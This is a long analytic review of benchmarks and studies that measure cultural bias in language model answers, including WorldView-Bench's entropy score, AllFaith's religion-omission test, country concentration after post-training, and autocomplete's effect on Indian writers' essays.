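Mushtaq and colleagues released the benchmark in 2025, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published it in April 2026 with the same eight models and main results. The five researchers had already tried the method on a smaller scale in *Toward Inclusive Educational AI* (2025), where they asked four models 47 questions meant for students, on subjects ranging from ethics to mathematics.

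### The questions

WorldView-Bench has 175 questions, 25 in each of seven areas: ethics, religion, lifestyle, cultural norms, traditions, history and technology. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, wrote the questions. A language model then checked each question against a set of rules and five philosophical ideas, such as John Rawls's veil of ignorance and Jürgen Habermas's conditions for fair debate, and suggested revisions. Two human experts decided which revisions to accept.

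All five ideas come from Western philosophers (the others are Socrates, Gadamer and Foucault), an odd choice for a benchmark meant to detect Western dominance. Mushtaq and colleagues concede that their human reviewers also brought their own cultural assumptions, and plan to recruit reviewers from more regions.

The wording of a question can influence which traditions a model mentions. One of the ethics questions asks whether it is ever justifiable to sacrifice individual rights for the greater good, which sets the individual against society. Another asks how different cultures interpret and commemorate historical events, so a model that mentions several cultures is only answering the question. A third asks whether artificial intelligence can develop consciousness, which gives a model much less reason to mention any culture. The same models would probably score higher on a benchmark with more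 questions like the one about commemoration.

### From an answer to a score

Each model answers in its own words, with an instruction to be accurate. GPT-4o then picks out the passages that refer to a cultural perspective, explicitly or implicitly, and assigns each to one of eight classes: Western, Eastern, Islamic, South Asian, Latin American, African, Indigenous and "Others". The benchmark has no answer key. Mushtaq and colleagues chose not to collect reference answers from people, because those answers would reflect their writers' biases.

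If GPT-4o finds $R_i$ references to class $i$, that class's share of all the references is

$$p_i = \frac{R_i}{\sum_j R_j}.$$

The next step measures how evenly the references are spread, using entropy:

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \log p_i,$$

where a class with no references adds nothing. Entropy is zero when every reference falls in one class and reaches its maximum, $\log n$, when all $n$ classes have equal shares. Dividing by that maximum gives a score from 0 to 1:

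$$S = \frac{H}{\log n}.$$

Suppose 90% of a model's references are Western and 10% are Islamic. With natural logarithms, $H = -(0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.325$. Since $\ln 8 \approx 2.079$, the score is $0.325 / 2.079 \approx 0.16$.

Mushtaq and colleagues treat the score as a percentage, so that a model with 0.13 is "13% culturally inclusive". This is misleading, because a model that divided its references equally between Western and Islamic thought would score only 0.33. The score $S$ is easier to interpret when converted to $8^S$, the number of equally used classes that would produce the same score. The table shows $8^S$ for some invented sets of references.

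| References | Score | Equivalent number of equal classes |
|---|---|---|
| 90% Western, 10% Islamic | 0.16 | 1.4 |
| 90% Islamic, 10% Western | 0.16 | 1.4 |
| 90% "Others", 10% Western | 0.16 | 1.4 |
| 90% Western, the rest spread equally over seven classes | 0.25 | 1.7 |
| 50% Western, 50% Islamic | 0.33 | 2 |
| Equal shares for seven classes, nothing in "Others" | 0.94 | 7 |
| Equal shares for all eight classes | 1.00 | 8 |

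The formulas work for one answer or for a pooled set of answers, and the choice can change the result completely. If eight answers each draw on a single tradition, and no two draw on the same one, they average 0 when scored separately but score 1 when pooled, even though each answer still presents only one tradition.

### Results for eight older models

The average score was 0.13, equivalent to about 1.3 classes. Llama 3.1 8B scored highest, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The other models were Mistral 7B, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Command-R, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, and Fanar. Surprisingly, the small Llama model scored higher than GPT-4o, which suggests that the score depends on something other than how much knowledge a model contains.

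Mushtaq and colleagues call these eight models "frontier", but three have fewer than nine billion parameters, and newer models have replaced them all. Nobody seems to have published results for the models of late 2026, so the figure of 0.13 describes older models.

The Qatar Computing Research Institute built Fanar for Arabic speakers, but the model's results were almost the same as those of the other models. Western references were more common than references to any other named culture, and Islamic references were only very slightly more common than in the other models' answers. Mushtaq and colleagues conclude that even a model developed in an Arabic setting is culturally unsuitable in its default form.

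This seems too strong, because all the questions were in English and none suggested that the user was Muslim or Arab. Later Fanar systems could answer most of the multiple-choice questions on classical Islamic scholarship in IslamicTurathBench, so a shortage of Islamic references needn't mean a lack of knowledge. Mushtaq and colleagues list the reliance on English as a significant limitation. Asking Fanar the same 175 questions in Arabic would be an easy and useful next step.

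AceGPT-7B, another Arabic model, had a similar result. Its developers post-trained it to represent Arabic-speaking culture, but *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* reports that its answers to the ten questions behind the cultural map did not move towards Arab values. The paper attributes the Western lean of models less to their training data than to how researchers have used the survey, asking a few questions in English. Fanar's result may also be due more to this use of the survey than to its training data.

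### A pluralist prompt and a team of agents

Mushtaq and colleagues tried two remedies, both drawn from Şentürk's theory of multiplexity. The simpler one is a system prompt, an instruction given before the question, that tells the model to act as a critical social scientist, accept several sources of knowledge, and prefer "both-and" thinking.

With this prompt, the average score doubled to 0.26. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored much higher than the rest, at 0.56, which is about the score for an even split across three classes. The other seven models averaged about 0.22.

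A rise of this size can happen without Western thought becoming less dominant. In the table above, Western references stay at nine tenths of the total, and the score goes from 0.16 to 0.25 only because the remaining tenth is spread over more classes. Mushtaq and colleagues do report that the Western share shrank under the new prompt, but a reader couldn't tell this from the scores alone.

The other remedy uses a group of agents, which are copies of a model with different instructions. All ran on GPT-4o because the coordinating software fully supported only OpenAI's models. Each cultural agent wrote from one tradition's perspective, and a final "multiplex agent" combined their contributions into one answer. The combined answers scored 0.94.

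The design makes such a result nearly inevitable. The Islamic agent is instructed to represent Islamic values and to refer to the Qur'an, hadith and scholars such as al-Ghazali in historical, philosophical or ethical discussions. In the earlier educational study, Mushtaq and colleagues also set a word count for each agent before the final agent combined their answers. If seven agents contribute equally and the final agent keeps what they wrote, each tradition will have about a seventh of the references.

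The reported score is almost exactly what this would produce:

$$S = \frac{\log 7}{\log 8} \approx 0.94.$$

Mushtaq and colleagues describe the shares as close to 14% for each of the eight classes, but eight such shares would total 112%. Seven would total 98%, leaving almost nothing for "Others". This fits their suggestion that the agents' assigned roles steered them away from references outside those seven cultures.

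Comparing 0.94 with 0.13 also exaggerates the gain somewhat, because 0.13 is an average over eight models and the agents used only GPT-4o. In the educational study, which allows a fairer comparison, GPT-4o scored 0.02 by itself, 0.28 with the pluralist prompt and 0.98 as a group of agents. The increase is very large in both comparisons, but it measures whether GPT-4o follows an instruction to write about seven traditions, not which traditions it would mention without being told to.

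GPT-4o evidently had something to write about each tradition, so lack of knowledge can't fully explain its low score without the agents. McKenna and Tshuma noticed the same gap with African theorists. Mushtaq and colleagues don't compare the agents with a single copy of GPT-4o instructed to write one paragraph from each perspective, which would cost less and might score just as well. They acknowledge the cost of running several agents but say that short, targeted contributions keep it down.

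They also suggest using their metric to help train models, so that the improvement becomes permanent. This would be risky if the score became the target, because a model could earn a high score by adding a sentence from each tradition to every answer, even when it was irrelevant to the question.

### Which tradition dominates

Entropy depends on the sizes of the shares, not on which class each share belongs to. The first three rows of the table have the same score, although one describes a Western bias, another an Islamic bias and the third a model that makes few references to any named tradition. A low score therefore can't show Western bias unless the researcher also reports the shares. Mushtaq and colleagues report them in charts that give each class a box sized in proportion to its share.

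The dominant culture can change with the language of the question. In *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate*, Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested models on everyday topics such as food and festivals. When they asked in Chinese and used standard methods of generating answers, 38% to 48% of the answers leaned towards East Asian culture and 8% to 14% towards Western culture. An entropy score could stay the same if the two cultures swapped shares.

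The "Others" class is a bigger problem because it mixes minor cultures and decolonial and interdisciplinary approaches with references that are not cultural at all. An answer about machine consciousness might mention neurons, computation and experiments, and GPT-4o could put all of these in "Others". If the answer contained no other references, it would score 0, the same as an answer that cited only Kant and Locke.

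Mushtaq and colleagues write that Western references were overwhelmingly prevalent in the baseline answers, "except for" the "Others" class. But "Western" and "Others" can't both be large in a typical model, because pooled references can score 0.13 only if at least 92% of them fall in a single class. If that class is "Western", the finding is a severe Western bias. If it is "Others", at most 8% of the references are Western, and the main finding is that the model rarely refers to any of the seven named cultures.

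The remedies may also work partly by changing this class. Agents that replace remarks about neurons with quotations from Confucius and the *Bhagavad Gita* will raise the score even if the number of Western references stays the same. A better calculation would leave out the non-cultural references, put the minor cultures in a separate class, and report the model's total number of references separately.

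Tan and colleagues treat neutral answers differently. Their judges can label an answer as having no cultural bias if it favours no culture or covers several. They argue that a scheme without this option forces every answer into some cultural category. An answer with no cultural references would get their best possible label but the worst possible score on WorldView-Bench.

### Scores from few references

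Entropy is also unreliable when an answer contains few references. An answer with two references can't score above 0.33 even if they come from different traditions, and one with three can't score above 0.53. A model that writes short answers will therefore look less inclusive than one that writes long answers. In the educational study, the prompt set a word count and told the models to give "just accurate answers", which leaves little room to mention seven traditions.

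*Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity* (2025) offers a simple solution. It divides the entropy by the highest value possible for the number of items collected. Two references to two different traditions would then score 1 instead of 0.33. That score may be too generous for a long essay, but the method separates how evenly a model spreads its references from how many it makes.

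Another solution is the Miller–Madow correction. Small samples tend to make entropy look too low, so the correction adds $(m-1)/(2N)$ to $H$, where $m$ is the number of classes that appear and $N$ is the number of references. For nine Western references and one Islamic one, the score rises from 0.16 to 0.18. For ninety Western references and ten Islamic ones, it hardly changes.

*Who Brought Easter Eggs to Eid?* (2026), a study of how models adapt mathematics problems to other languages and regions, used this correction to check its results. Adaptation reduced the variety of cultural references in all 21 combinations of language and model, by an average of 0.206 bits before the correction and 0.250 after it. The study also shows that differences are harder to detect in small samples. Of the groups with five or fewer observations, 82% showed no difference in entropy, compared with 6% of groups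 with more than 20.

WorldView-Bench can't detect a lack of variety within a tradition. The same names, foods and places kept recurring in the adapted problems, and a model could likewise give Islamic thought exactly an eighth of its references but cite al-Ghazali every time. The agents' instructions encourage this, since he is the only scholar they name. Recording each thinker as well as each class would show whether a model that spreads its references evenly across traditions cites only a few thinkers from each.

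### GPT-4o as the labeller

GPT-4o labels the references, and Mushtaq and colleagues concede that the scores become less reliable if it misses or misclassifies subtle ones. They report no comparison of its labels with those of human readers.

For example, suppose a set of answers contains 50 Western references and 10 from each of five other traditions, which gives a score of 0.72. If the labeller finds every Western reference but only half of the others, it will count 50 Western references and 5 from each of the other traditions. The score falls to 0.56 and the Western share rises from 50% to 67%, although the answers are the same.

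The class descriptions, which link Western thought with rationalism and human rights, could also bias the labels toward Western thought. An argument that gives reasons and mentions rights, but names no thinker, could easily count as an implicit Western reference. For example, Gyekye's defence of individual rights could get this label if the model left out his name.

No one has directly tested GPT-4o on this task, but there is evidence from similar tasks. Tan and colleagues had eight models judge the same answers for cultural bias. GPT-4o wrote the answers, first directly and then by summarising the conclusions of a debate between five cultural personas. The table gives the share of answers to English questions that six of these judges labelled unbiased.

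| Judge | Direct answers | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GLM4 | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 73% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 30% | 21% |
| Mistral | 17% | 17% |
| Llama 70B | 10% | 11% |

The share of GPT-4o's direct answers rated free of cultural bias ranged from almost none to almost all, depending on the judge. The six judges also disagreed about whether the debate helped. The ratings given by GPT-4o improved by far the most, while DeepSeek-R1 rated the answers worse after the debate. A preference for its own writing doesn't fully explain GPT-4o's result, because its ratings also rose from 49% to 87% when a Mistral model had written the answers.

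Labellers would probably disagree less about references than about bias, because labelling a reference to Confucius is a less vague task than deciding whether an answer is biased. The disagreement over bias is still a good reason not to rely on one labeller, and Tan and colleagues take a majority vote among judges with different cultural personas. But if one model plays all the judges, their votes may share its mistakes. Judges with cultural personas may also be especially receptive to answers from debaters with similar personas.

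Newer judges aren't reliable for every culture either. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) compared LLM judges' scores for illustrated stories with scores from members of five African communities. GPT-5.5's scores correlated strongly with Luo raters' scores (0.88) but only weakly with Xhosa raters' (0.28). The Luo and Xhosa raters agreed among themselves about equally well, so disagreement among raters doesn't explain the gap. A labeller that passed a check on Luo material could still fail on Xhosa material, so researchers would have to check it separately for each tradition they count.

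Fluent writing may make a model's weaknesses as a judge harder to notice. When Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the Igbo explanations for Uzor and colleagues, its average scores were closest to the human linguist's on language quality.

GPT-4o is also a closed product, and Mushtaq and colleagues admit that relying on it to label answers makes their results harder to reproduce. If OpenAI changes or withdraws it, later researchers won't know whether a different score comes from the model they are testing or from the labeller. Mushtaq and colleagues could partly solve this by publishing the models' answers, so that anyone could label them again.

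### What a count of references leaves out

A false reference counts as much as a true one. If a model got al-Ghazali's ruling on the sinking ship backwards, GPT-4o should still label it as one Islamic reference. The score also can't distinguish an answer that applies his conditions from one that only mentions his name.

The score also doesn't account for relevance. Mushtaq and colleagues write that inclusivity matters for questions that benefit from several cultural perspectives, but the formula doesn't limit the score to those questions. The educational study included five questions on mathematics and five on optimisation, and still treated 12.5% for each of the eight classes as the ideal. An explanation of how to minimise a function doesn't need to devote an eighth of its references to Latin American thought. The low scores in that study, 3.25% on average, may partly reflect the subjects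 of the questions. Even for ethical questions, equal shares are only one possible standard.

A separate measure covers attitude. GPT-4o labels each answer's tone towards a culture as positive, neutral or negative. Mushtaq and colleagues treat a larger share of positive answers as an improvement, and argue that a neutral tone may mean the model does not consider a culture worthy of positive regard. GPT-4o labelled 67.7% of the agents' answers as positive.

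This could be true of a model that praised Western thought and described everything else flatly. But a good explanation often calls for a neutral tone. An accurate account of how the Hanafi and Maliki schools disagree about marriage needn't praise either, and a flattering account could be full of mistakes. A more useful check would compare the model's tone across traditions on the same question, so that equal neutrality counted as equal treatment.

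Checking accuracy is harder, but researchers have begun to work on it. In the benchmark *JuICE* (2026), people mark the exact passages of long answers that contain cultural errors, and researchers test whether LLM judges find the same passages. *JuICE* cites a study by Sachdeva and colleagues that found only moderate agreement between models and people on this kind of marking. WorldView-Bench gives GPT-4o a similar task, picking references out of essays. If people marked even a few hundred of those references for accuracy and relevance, researchers could recalculate the shares using only the accurate, relevant ones and see how much of the 0.94 remains.

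## Audits of what open answers leave out

Researchers can search a model's answers for stereotypes, but omissions are harder to study because every answer leaves out far more than it includes. A reply to someone in mourning that doesn't mention Islam probably doesn't mention Stoicism or Ubuntu either. To call one of these omissions a bias, a researcher needs a reason to expect the missing item in the answer.

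Researchers don't always state that reason. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) breaks definitions of erasure into parts, including what is missing and what should have been there instead. For example, a 2024 survey of bias in language models by Gallegos and colleagues defines erasure as the omission or invisibility of a social group's language and experiences. Readers have to work out what should have been there instead, and the definition doesn't specify how much of a group's experience any one answer should include.

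### Religion in everyday advice

*Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (Wingate, Carty and colleagues, 2026), which was prompted by a survey of the public, defines omissive bias as a model's systematic failure to bring up a relevant perspective. Its AllFaith benchmark tests for this with 150 open questions about ethics and personal troubles, such as how to practise forgiveness or whether friends may lie to each other. The questions don't ask about religion. Most of the researchers work at four American universities with religious ties: Brigham Young (Latter-day Saint), Baylor (Baptist), Notre Dame (Catholic) and Yeshiva (Jewish).

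In May 2026 the researchers put each question once to 27 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro also served as the judge, rating the amount of religion in each answer from 0 to 4. The researchers counted any rating above 0 as a mention, a deliberately low threshold that a rabbi in a list of people to talk to would meet. Even so, the models mentioned religion in an average of 8.4% of answers. Most models were close to 10%, though Grok 4.20 mentioned religion noticeably more often.

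In one of the published examples, the judge seems to have been stricter than its instructions. A user says they made a lot of mistakes in the past year and asks what to do. GPT-5.4's answer ends by suggesting a talk with "a therapist, counselor, spiritual advisor, or trusted mentor". The judge gave it 0, although "spiritual advisor" seems to be the kind of passing mention that should earn a 1. Wingate and colleagues leave further testing of the judge to future work.

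For the comparison with people, 1,125 American adults each rated ten questions from a larger pool of 343. They rated whether they would expect an answer to refer to religious ideas, practices or leaders, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The average was about 3, or "maybe", for nearly every kind of question. Religious respondents gave higher ratings, but non-religious respondents also gave moderate ones.

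Across the 343 questions, the correlation between how much people expected religion to come up and how much the models mentioned it was only 0.257, so expectations account for less than 7% of the variation in the models' mentions. This weak correlation is more informative than the low average, because a model that mentioned religion in only a tenth of its answers could still correlate fairly well with the survey if those were the answers where people most expected it. Part of the weakness may come from the survey, though. Each question had only 32 or 33 raters, and the questions' average ratings were close together, so chance would have affected their order.

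### How the 150 questions were chosen

The figure of 0.084 comes from only 150 of the 343 questions, and Wingate and colleagues picked the ones with the largest mismatch between people and models. Suppose the models had mentioned religion on 100 of the 343 questions, and people expected it equally on all of them. The 150 largest mismatches would then all come from the other 243 questions, and the models would score zero. The benchmark can still compare one model with another, but it can't measure how often models mention religion in everyday advice.

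Selecting questions for mismatch probably inflates the human ratings as well. If people in general would rate two questions the same, the one whose 33 raters happened to rate it higher is more likely to be selected. A new survey on the same 150 questions would probably find somewhat lower expectations.

The questions had already been filtered before this step. Wingate and colleagues began with WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and extracted about 1.2 million possible questions. They then instructed a language model to keep a question only if a strong answer would probably be incomplete without religion, spirituality or some other ultimate belief, which left roughly 4,500. Another automated filter and a manual review reduced these to 205. This is a sensible way to find questions where religion might matter, but it makes a test of other language models depend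 on how one model classified the questions.

The researchers added 138 questions from Latter-day Saint, Jewish, Protestant and Catholic sources, and none from Muslim, Hindu or Buddhist ones. Of the 41 added questions that reached the final benchmark, 26 came from Latter-day Saint materials.

AllFaith's scoring also counts all religions alike, so a model that only suggested talking to a pastor would score as well as one that drew on Islam, Judaism and Hinduism where each was relevant. AllFaith therefore can't show which religious traditions a model neglects. American expectations are also an odd standard for a product used worldwide. According to OpenAI figures in Evangelicals Now's *70 million religious questions put to ChatGPT each week* (2026), 45% of ChatGPT users' religious enquiries concern Islam and 34% Christianity.

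A model that doesn't mention religion may still be able to say plenty about it when asked. Graham and Noble (2026), in *Benchmark Chrétien de l'IA 2026*, tested 46 models against Christian teaching and found that scores on ethical questions changed significantly when the prompt added "according to Christianity". Their benchmark gives higher scores to answers that agree more closely with Christian teaching, whereas AllFaith gives credit for any mention of religion.

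Wingate and colleagues' most interesting claim is that models treat religion as a philosophical topic but leave it out as a practical resource. Their paper contradicts itself on this. The results section reports that models mentioned religion more on grief and happiness, and less on personal ethics and the meaning of life. The later discussion, which the abstract follows, lists grief and happiness among the topics where models mentioned religion least, and death, truth and the foundations of morality among those where they mentioned it most.

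The two passages use different category names, so one may describe the final benchmark and the other the full pool. If so, choosing the questions with the largest mismatches could have caused the reversal. If models often mentioned religion when asked about death, this selection would have removed many of those questions and left the ones where the models didn't mention it. The contrast between philosophical and practical questions is a hypothesis until the researchers clarify this.

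### Expecting religion and wanting it

One of the benchmark questions is "How old is the universe?" After Wingate and colleagues reduced the ratings to yes or no, apparently counting "maybe" as yes, human expectation of religious content was 0.65, while the models scored 0.00. GPT-5.4 answered that the universe is about 13.8 billion years old and summarised the evidence. Wingate and colleagues say it left out creation narratives, young-earth and old-earth creationism, and the long dialogue between cosmology and religious belief.

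GPT-5.4's answer seems right as it stands. Young-earth creationists usually put the age of the universe at 6,000 to 10,000 years, which is too low by a factor of more than a million, and a model that offered this as another perspective would mislead the user. A user who wants to know how Jews or Muslims have interpreted their scriptures in light of cosmology can ask. The filtering instructions for the WildChat questions were to discard mainly factual ones, so this question may have come from the added set.

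The survey measured what people expect to hear, which may differ from what they want to hear or what a good answer would contain. Its instructions described questions that might come up "between two ordinary people" and didn't mention AI. An atheist in a small Alabama town might well expect a neighbour to bring up God, and be relieved when a chatbot doesn't. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 73% of Americans said AI should play no role in advising people about their faith in God. Advising people about their faith is a narrower matter than mentioning prayer in an answer about grief, and opinion on it is divided. Religion Unplugged's *New Study Shows Christians Trust AI For Their Spiritual Growth* reports Barna Group research in which one adult in three considered AI's spiritual guidance as trustworthy as a pastor's.

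*AI stumbles on questions of faith* (Axios, 2026) describes the goal of Wingate and colleagues as calibration, meaning that a model should recognise when religious resources are relevant without assuming that the user wants them. A model could mention them as one option or ask whether the user is interested. But the benchmark rewards more frequent mentions of religion. A model would get a perfect score if it ended every reply with "you could also ask your pastor", or if every reply dismissed prayer as a waste of time.

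The case for including religion is much stronger when a tradition has something specific to contribute. Christian, Jewish and Muslim practices of repentance are directly relevant to the user who regrets a year of mistakes, and an answer could mention them in one sentence. Kant's strict view of lying and al-Nawawi's chapter on permissible lies would both improve an answer about whether friends may lie to each other. These judgments depend on what the traditions contain, so an auditor would need experts as well as a survey.

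### The pull towards Japan

An audit can also force a model to choose a country, so that when it leaves one out, others make up a larger share of its answers. Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, wrote 1,320 questions on 66 topics, from food and festivals to law and philosophy. One asks what the dominant religion is "in region/place" without naming a country, and the prompt tells the model to choose a place.

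They asked the questions in 24 languages. The eight models included GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3.2, most of them small or old by the standards of late 2026. Another copy of GPT-4o mini listed up to five places for each answer. The researchers checked 264 of its lists by hand in four languages and found about 95% of them correct on the stricter of two tests.

Each language produced 10,560 answers. The table converts the counts of mentions for some of the languages into rates per 100 answers.

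| Prompt language | Countries where the language is official | Japan | United States | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 31 | 27 | 19 | 2 |
| Russian | 36 | 13 | 6 | 2 |
| Chinese | 48 | 20 | 14 | 2 |
| Spanish | 66 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Arabic | 69 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Hindi | 70 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| Swahili | 78 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Hausa | 51 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 31 |

Answers leaned most towards countries where the prompt's language is official, which averaged 66 mentions per 100 answers across all 24 languages. This is often what a user would want, since someone who asks about wedding customs in Swahili is probably more interested in Tanzania than in the United States. But it helps some speakers of a language much more than others. In French, France received 4,656 of the 5,956 mentions of French-speaking countries, leaving few for Senegal, Cameroon and the rest of French-speaking Africa. In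 Portuguese, Brazil received 6,199 of the 7,719 mentions of Portuguese-speaking countries, so Angola and Mozambique can't have come up often.

Beyond these countries, the models concentrated on Japan and the United States. Japan averaged 577 mentions per language and the United States 414, followed by India with 197 and China with 170. Egypt had 56. Five of the eight models mentioned Japan most often, two mentioned the United States most often, and one was tied.

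Japan's lead is less universal than the paper's title suggests. Among the 22 languages other than English and Japanese, Japan was ahead of the United States in eleven and behind it in the other eleven. Nearly half of Japan's mentions outside Japanese came from English, Chinese and Russian. Still, even English prompts produced more references to Japan (2,893) than to the United States (2,028).

The models also named a wider range of places in languages with more text on the web. A language's share of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the number of different places named. On average, a model named 157 places in English and 38 in Amharic. Scarce training text is a likely reason, although a model with weak Amharic may also just repeat its safest answer.

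### Before and after post-training

To find out when the pull towards Japan begins, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared eight older open models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families before and after post-training, using only English. The table gives the average number of mentions for each model's 1,320 questions.

| | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 148 | 341 |
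| United States | 299 | 343 |
| India | 146 | 92 |
| China | 70 | 97 |
| France | 53 | 23 |
| Germany | 43 | 20 |
| Brazil | 43 | 33 |
| Mexico | 34 | 14 |
| Egypt | 22 | 14 |
| No usable answer | 243 | 13 |

They conclude that post-training concentrates answers on Japan and the United States. The evidence is clear for Japan, whose mentions rose in all eight models, but mixed for the United States, whose mentions rose in four and fell in four. The post-trained models also answered many more of the questions. Relative to the number of usable answers, mentions of the United States fell from 28% to 26%, while mentions of Japan rose from 14% to 26%.

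The average for China hides a difference between developers. Mentions of China fell in all five models from Meta, Google and Mistral, and rose in all three from the Chinese company Alibaba, in one case from 32 to 310. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues suggest that post-training overrides differences between developers, but these figures are evidence against that.

They then looked at the OLMo models, whose developer also publishes versions from partway through post-training. Most of the change came with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. At that step, mentions of Japan in one OLMo-3 model rose from 35 to 395. In the smaller OLMo-2 model, mentions of the United States rose most, from 97 to 520. This suggests that the choice of example answers matters, and someone could test this by counting how often each country appears in them.

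The comparison is imperfect because models without post-training don't reliably answer questions. The researchers therefore gave these models a prompt with worked examples, two of which began by choosing a country. They discarded any answer that merely repeated those countries. They also tried the same prompt on three fully trained OLMo models, and Japan and the United States remained prominent, so the prompt doesn't seem to explain the main result.

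These findings are better described as a concentration on a few internationally famous cultures, including American culture, than as Western dominance. The country that gained the most mentions from post-training isn't Western, and France and Germany lost more than half of theirs. Mexico and Egypt also lost mentions, so post-training didn't help neglected cultures in general.

Models can also mention Japan often without taking a Japanese point of view. They may have picked up the habit from foreigners who use Japan as their standard example of a distinctive culture. *Which Cultural Lens Do Models Adopt?* (2025) introduces a test that could help detect this. It uses 4,000 prompts for interview scripts in different cultural settings to check whether a model writes about each culture as an insider or an outsider. Most of the 66 topics concern customs and institutions, so an answer about Japanese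 food or festivals counts as much as one about Zen.

The results for Arabic are compatible with those of Naous and colleagues, in which models suggested wine and whisky after the sunset prayer, because the tasks differ. A model can set its answer in Cairo when it has to choose a country and still suggest alcohol after the prayer when it has to complete a sentence.

### African thinkers on development

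McKenna and Tshuma closely read 112 outputs (the 96 stories and 16 answers about development), mostly from the free versions of the four chatbots. They relied on their own knowledge of African scholarship to decide what was missing.

Besides Amin, Mbembe and Rodney, the thinkers they looked for in vain include:

- Frantz Fanon, the Martinique-born psychiatrist who joined Algeria's struggle for independence
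- Julius Nyerere, Tanzania's first president, whose *ujamaa* policy modelled socialism on the extended family
- Claude Ake, a Nigerian political economist who criticised the market reforms that international lenders demanded in the 1980s
- Ndongo Samba Sylla, a Senegalese economist
- Ndlovu-Gatsheni, whose account of epistemic freedom they apply to the chatbots
- the feminist scholars Sylvia Tamale, Amina Mama and Oyèrónkẹ́ Oyěwùmí.

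The answers also left out ideas, and this is the stronger finding, because a model can present an idea without naming anybody. When asked how aid organisations should work in Africa, all four chatbots recommended local ownership, building local capacity and accountability to the people receiving aid. None of their answers discussed whether aid can produce development at all or mainly keeps countries dependent. When asked what developing countries need, they listed needs such as good governance, infrastructure and access to technology. The answers presented women as a means to growth, as when Grok recommended giving women in processing industries assets and skills, but not as people with their own theories of development.

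McKenna and Tshuma don't report how many Western theorists were named in the answers. If Moyo's was the only name, the omission of Amin's may just reflect how chatbots write short policy summaries. If Western economists were regularly cited in the answers, the omission would be much more suspicious. Anyone who reads the answers first can always find thinkers who are missing from them, so a follow-up study should choose its list in advance.

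With only sixteen answers, Amin could also be missing by chance. If each answer had the same probability $p$ of mentioning him, all sixteen would leave him out with probability $(1-p)^{16}$, which stays above 5% until $p$ reaches about 0.17. So sixteen answers without him would not be very surprising even if a chatbot mentioned him in one answer out of six. For a single question, with one answer from each of four chatbots, $p$ could be as high as 0.53 by the same 5% threshold. The absence of nearly everyone on a long list is better evidence than the absence of one person, but it still can't give a reliable rate for a particular chatbot.

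McKenna and Tshuma suggest that African theory hardly appears in the answers because it is so marginal in the training data. The examples used in post-training could also be responsible, since in Fernandez de Landa and colleagues' experiment, post-training changed which countries came up while the pre-training data stayed the same. Asking an open model the four development questions before and after post-training would be a simple way to check.

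McKenna and Tshuma gave the chatbots the same two story openings with twelve different names, so comparing the stories shows what each one leaves out. If Schalk gets a plan for the coming year and Nompilo doesn't, the omission is visible without an expert list of what to expect. They also found that male characters tended to get projects and careers, while female characters got feelings and family ties. Race and gender are hard to separate here because all three clearly Afrikaner names belong to men. Adding an Afrikaner woman's name would make it easier to tell whether Schalk gets his plans because he is white or because he is male.

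Because the sample is so small, the study's value is in its close reading. ChatGPT calls the term "underdeveloped" problematic and then uses it throughout its answer, and the answers about aid sound critical but share one set of assumptions. Counting names would miss both. A larger study could measure such patterns, for example by counting how often an answer criticises a term and then relies on it.

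They also noticed that a chatbot's information about the user can greatly change what it writes. When they gave ChatGPT the name "Sioux McKenna" with no other context, it wrote about a woman in a New York apartment overlooking Central Park, with a mysterious man in her dreams. When McKenna logged in and tried again, the character became a researcher drinking rooibos tea and thinking about a seminar in Makhanda, the South African town where McKenna works. An audit that used only new accounts would have missed the second story.

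## Evidence from products, their users and standard benchmarks

People often edit what a model writes before they use it, so some of the model's cultural bias may never reach the finished text. Researchers have tested experimentally how much remains.

### Autocomplete and Indian writers

For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. Everyone wrote four short pieces in English: essays on their favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. A random 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed, while the rest wrote without suggestions.

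The first food GPT-4o suggested to the Indian participants was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. Participants ignored about seven in eight suggestions, but the ones they accepted made up 53% of the average Indian participant's text and 42% of the average American's.

To compare the essays, Agarwal and colleagues converted each one into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning. For two essays with lists $a$ and $b$, the similarity is

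$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. The average similarity between Indian and American essays on the same topic was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them, an increase of 0.44 standard deviations.

This could mean that the Indians wrote more like Americans, or the reverse. To find out which, Agarwal and colleagues compared assisted essays from one country with unaided essays from the other. Suggestions brought the Indians' essays 0.22 standard deviations closer to the Americans' natural style, and the Americans' essays 0.12 closer to the Indians'. The shift towards American style was larger, but both effects are small. Essays also became more alike within each country, so part of the change is not specific to either culture's style. The test overstates the significance of the results because it treats 6,960 pairs of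 essays as independent, although only 118 people wrote them.

A program trained to tell Indian from American writers was right 90.6% of the time on unaided work and 83.5% on assisted work. On the emails alone, which don't mention biryani or Thanksgiving, its accuracy fell from 82.9% on unaided emails to 60% on assisted ones. Always guessing "Indian" would have scored 55% on the assisted emails. Better grammar doesn't seem to explain the drop in accuracy, since the suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both countries.

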